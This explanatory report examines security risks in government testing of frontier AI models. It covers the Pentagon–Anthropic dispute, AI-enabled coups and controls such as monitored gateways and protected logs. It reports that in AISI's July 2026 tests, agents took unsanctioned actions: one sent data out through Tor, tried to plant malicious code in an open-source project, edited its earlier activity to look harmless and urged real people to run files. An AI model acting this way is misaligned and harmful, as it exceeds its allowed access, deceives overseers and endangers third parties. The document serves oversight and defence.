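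Test results are also worth stealing. Attackers could learn from a leaked report which model is best at the step where they are stuck, which false story gets past the safeguards, or which software has unpatched flaws. Leaked jailbreak wordings would be nearly useless against an obedient model, but the false stories and software flaws would still be useful. If the NSA's secret benchmark leaked, a company could order an obedient model to fail exactly those questions.

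The testing systems can also leak information. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

In its July tests, AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, with no thief or dishonest employee involved. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, may overstate how often it would do this from a fresh start, because one agent left accounts, files and public instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and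 used.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the agent that was trying to plant malicious code in an open-source project had been publicly challenged and had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It had also tried to get real people to run files it sent them. AISI admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented harm.

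AISI had left the internet connection open so agents could download tools, and it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

An obedient model would not have carried out the attacks, but the set-up would still have been unsafe. A malicious employee could have used the same model with its classifiers off and an open connection, and no purpose-built system was monitoring the runs live. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, Britain's cyber-defence agency, said after the recent incidents that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

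AISI promised to allow internet access only when a test justified it, to monitor runs as they happened, and to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

These controls would also hinder a thief or a dishonest tester, who would have to get the model or its findings out through the same connections. If models became reliably obedient, an institute short of money might drop the controls as unnecessary and lose its protection against its own staff.

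### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over a government's use of an AI model involved a product rather than a test copy. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth and President Trump announced the ban.

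Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon officials replied that they already did not permit either use and that private companies could not dictate how the military used their systems, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology.

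The Pentagon has a good point that voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. But "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance if Congress hasn't caught up with what AI can do. Obedience would remove the risk of Claude collecting more than its user asked for. It would help less with autonomous weapons, because an obedient model can still mistake a bus for a tank. It would make intentional mass surveillance easier, since the model would never object. Even a law-following model would carry out mass surveillance if it was legal.

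Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law, which covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds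 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The appeals ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, and the California ruling remains in effect.

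Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

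A developer that gives the government a copy of an obedient model for testing could order the model to attack only the machines in the test. The order would enforce a limit that Anthropic could only write into a contract. If the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon might call such an order manipulation as well, and a developer that feared the label might hand over a copy with no limits.

### Pressure on findings

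In the dispute, the security judgement also came after a political decision. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Associated Press reports that Michael has since joined Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

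CAISI's staff are to report informally to a White House office. Officials there could gain from a finding that a friendly company's model gives no uplift or that a critic's model does, and outsiders can't check unpublished results.

Officials can also influence who gets to test. Kelly reports that the September request to withhold new models from AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". This lets American officials assess a model's dangers first and gives them some control over when anyone else can make their own assessment.

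A model's obedience wouldn't stop an official from altering a report. It might even make results easier to alter, because an obedient model used to grade the tests would grade generously if the person running it asked.

### Loyal AI and seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that loyal AI could help a small group seize power. Coups have so far needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and enough of those people could refuse to stop the coup from succeeding. If AI systems could do these jobs, plotters would need far fewer willing helpers. Leaders could openly deploy AI that was loyal only to them, or insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that other people relied on. A few people could also have sole access to AI with unmatched abilities in planning, hacking or weapons design.

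Surveillance illustrates how few people might be needed. If one analyst can review 50 people's messages a day, an agency needs 20,000 analysts to cover a million people, and some of them might object or talk to a journalist. At the price of AISI's cyber runs with Claude Opus, a model could read 10,000 tokens from each of the million people for about $8,500 a day. Even if new text cost ten times as much to process, the total would be about $31 million a year, which is three times CAISI's budget but would be easy to hide in the NSA's.

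Testing mainly increases the danger of a government having sole access to a model. The increase is probably small, because there are few testers, they typically have a new model for only weeks before others get it, and they don't run it across a whole government. A president who wanted loyal AI would gain much more from a contract to use it throughout the armed forces.

Testing can also make a coup harder, because without it only a developer's own staff would have the strongest model with its safeguards off. Outside testers might also find a secret loyalty that the company's leaders had planted, but they would have to look for it, since uplift tests wouldn't reveal it. The danger of a coup would grow considerably if an agency received every model early, kept the copies and told nobody.

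### Limits on testers

An agency would lower the risk of theft by deleting its copy of a model after testing. If a copy has a 1% chance of being stolen over a year, deleting it after 30 days would cut that chance to about 0.08%. But the agency will soon hold the next model, so some risk is always present. Nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted, either, so it is safer for the developer to keep the weights and let testers use the model remotely, unless the test questions are secret.

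Deleting model weights can also destroy evidence. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA advise operators to preserve weights as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The developer could keep the preserved copy.

The same practices recommend limiting agents to the access their task needs, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and closely watching any channel someone could use to copy the weights. The agencies wrote them for disobedient agents, but a gateway also records what a dishonest employee does. Access logs should show who ran the model and what they told it to attack. An obedient model would erase the log if its controller told it to, so the log must be out of reach of both the model and the testers. If the tests are too secret for the developer to see, an inspector general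 could hold the log.

Separating testers from operators matters most at the NSA. The staff who write and mark its tests could work in a unit that its hackers can't enter, and a rule could forbid them to pass on the model. They would report any flaws they found to the software's makers first. The NSA would be most tempted to break these rules in wartime, when courts are reluctant to interfere. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to pause the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, partly because it didn't want judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

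Legislators could oversee these rules in wartime too if agencies had to report to them regularly. Each report could list every model the agency held, the dates, whether the safeguards were off, how many people had access and any use outside testing, without revealing any test questions. Legislators would know only what the agency told them, so the inspector general who held the logs should check each report before legislators receive it.
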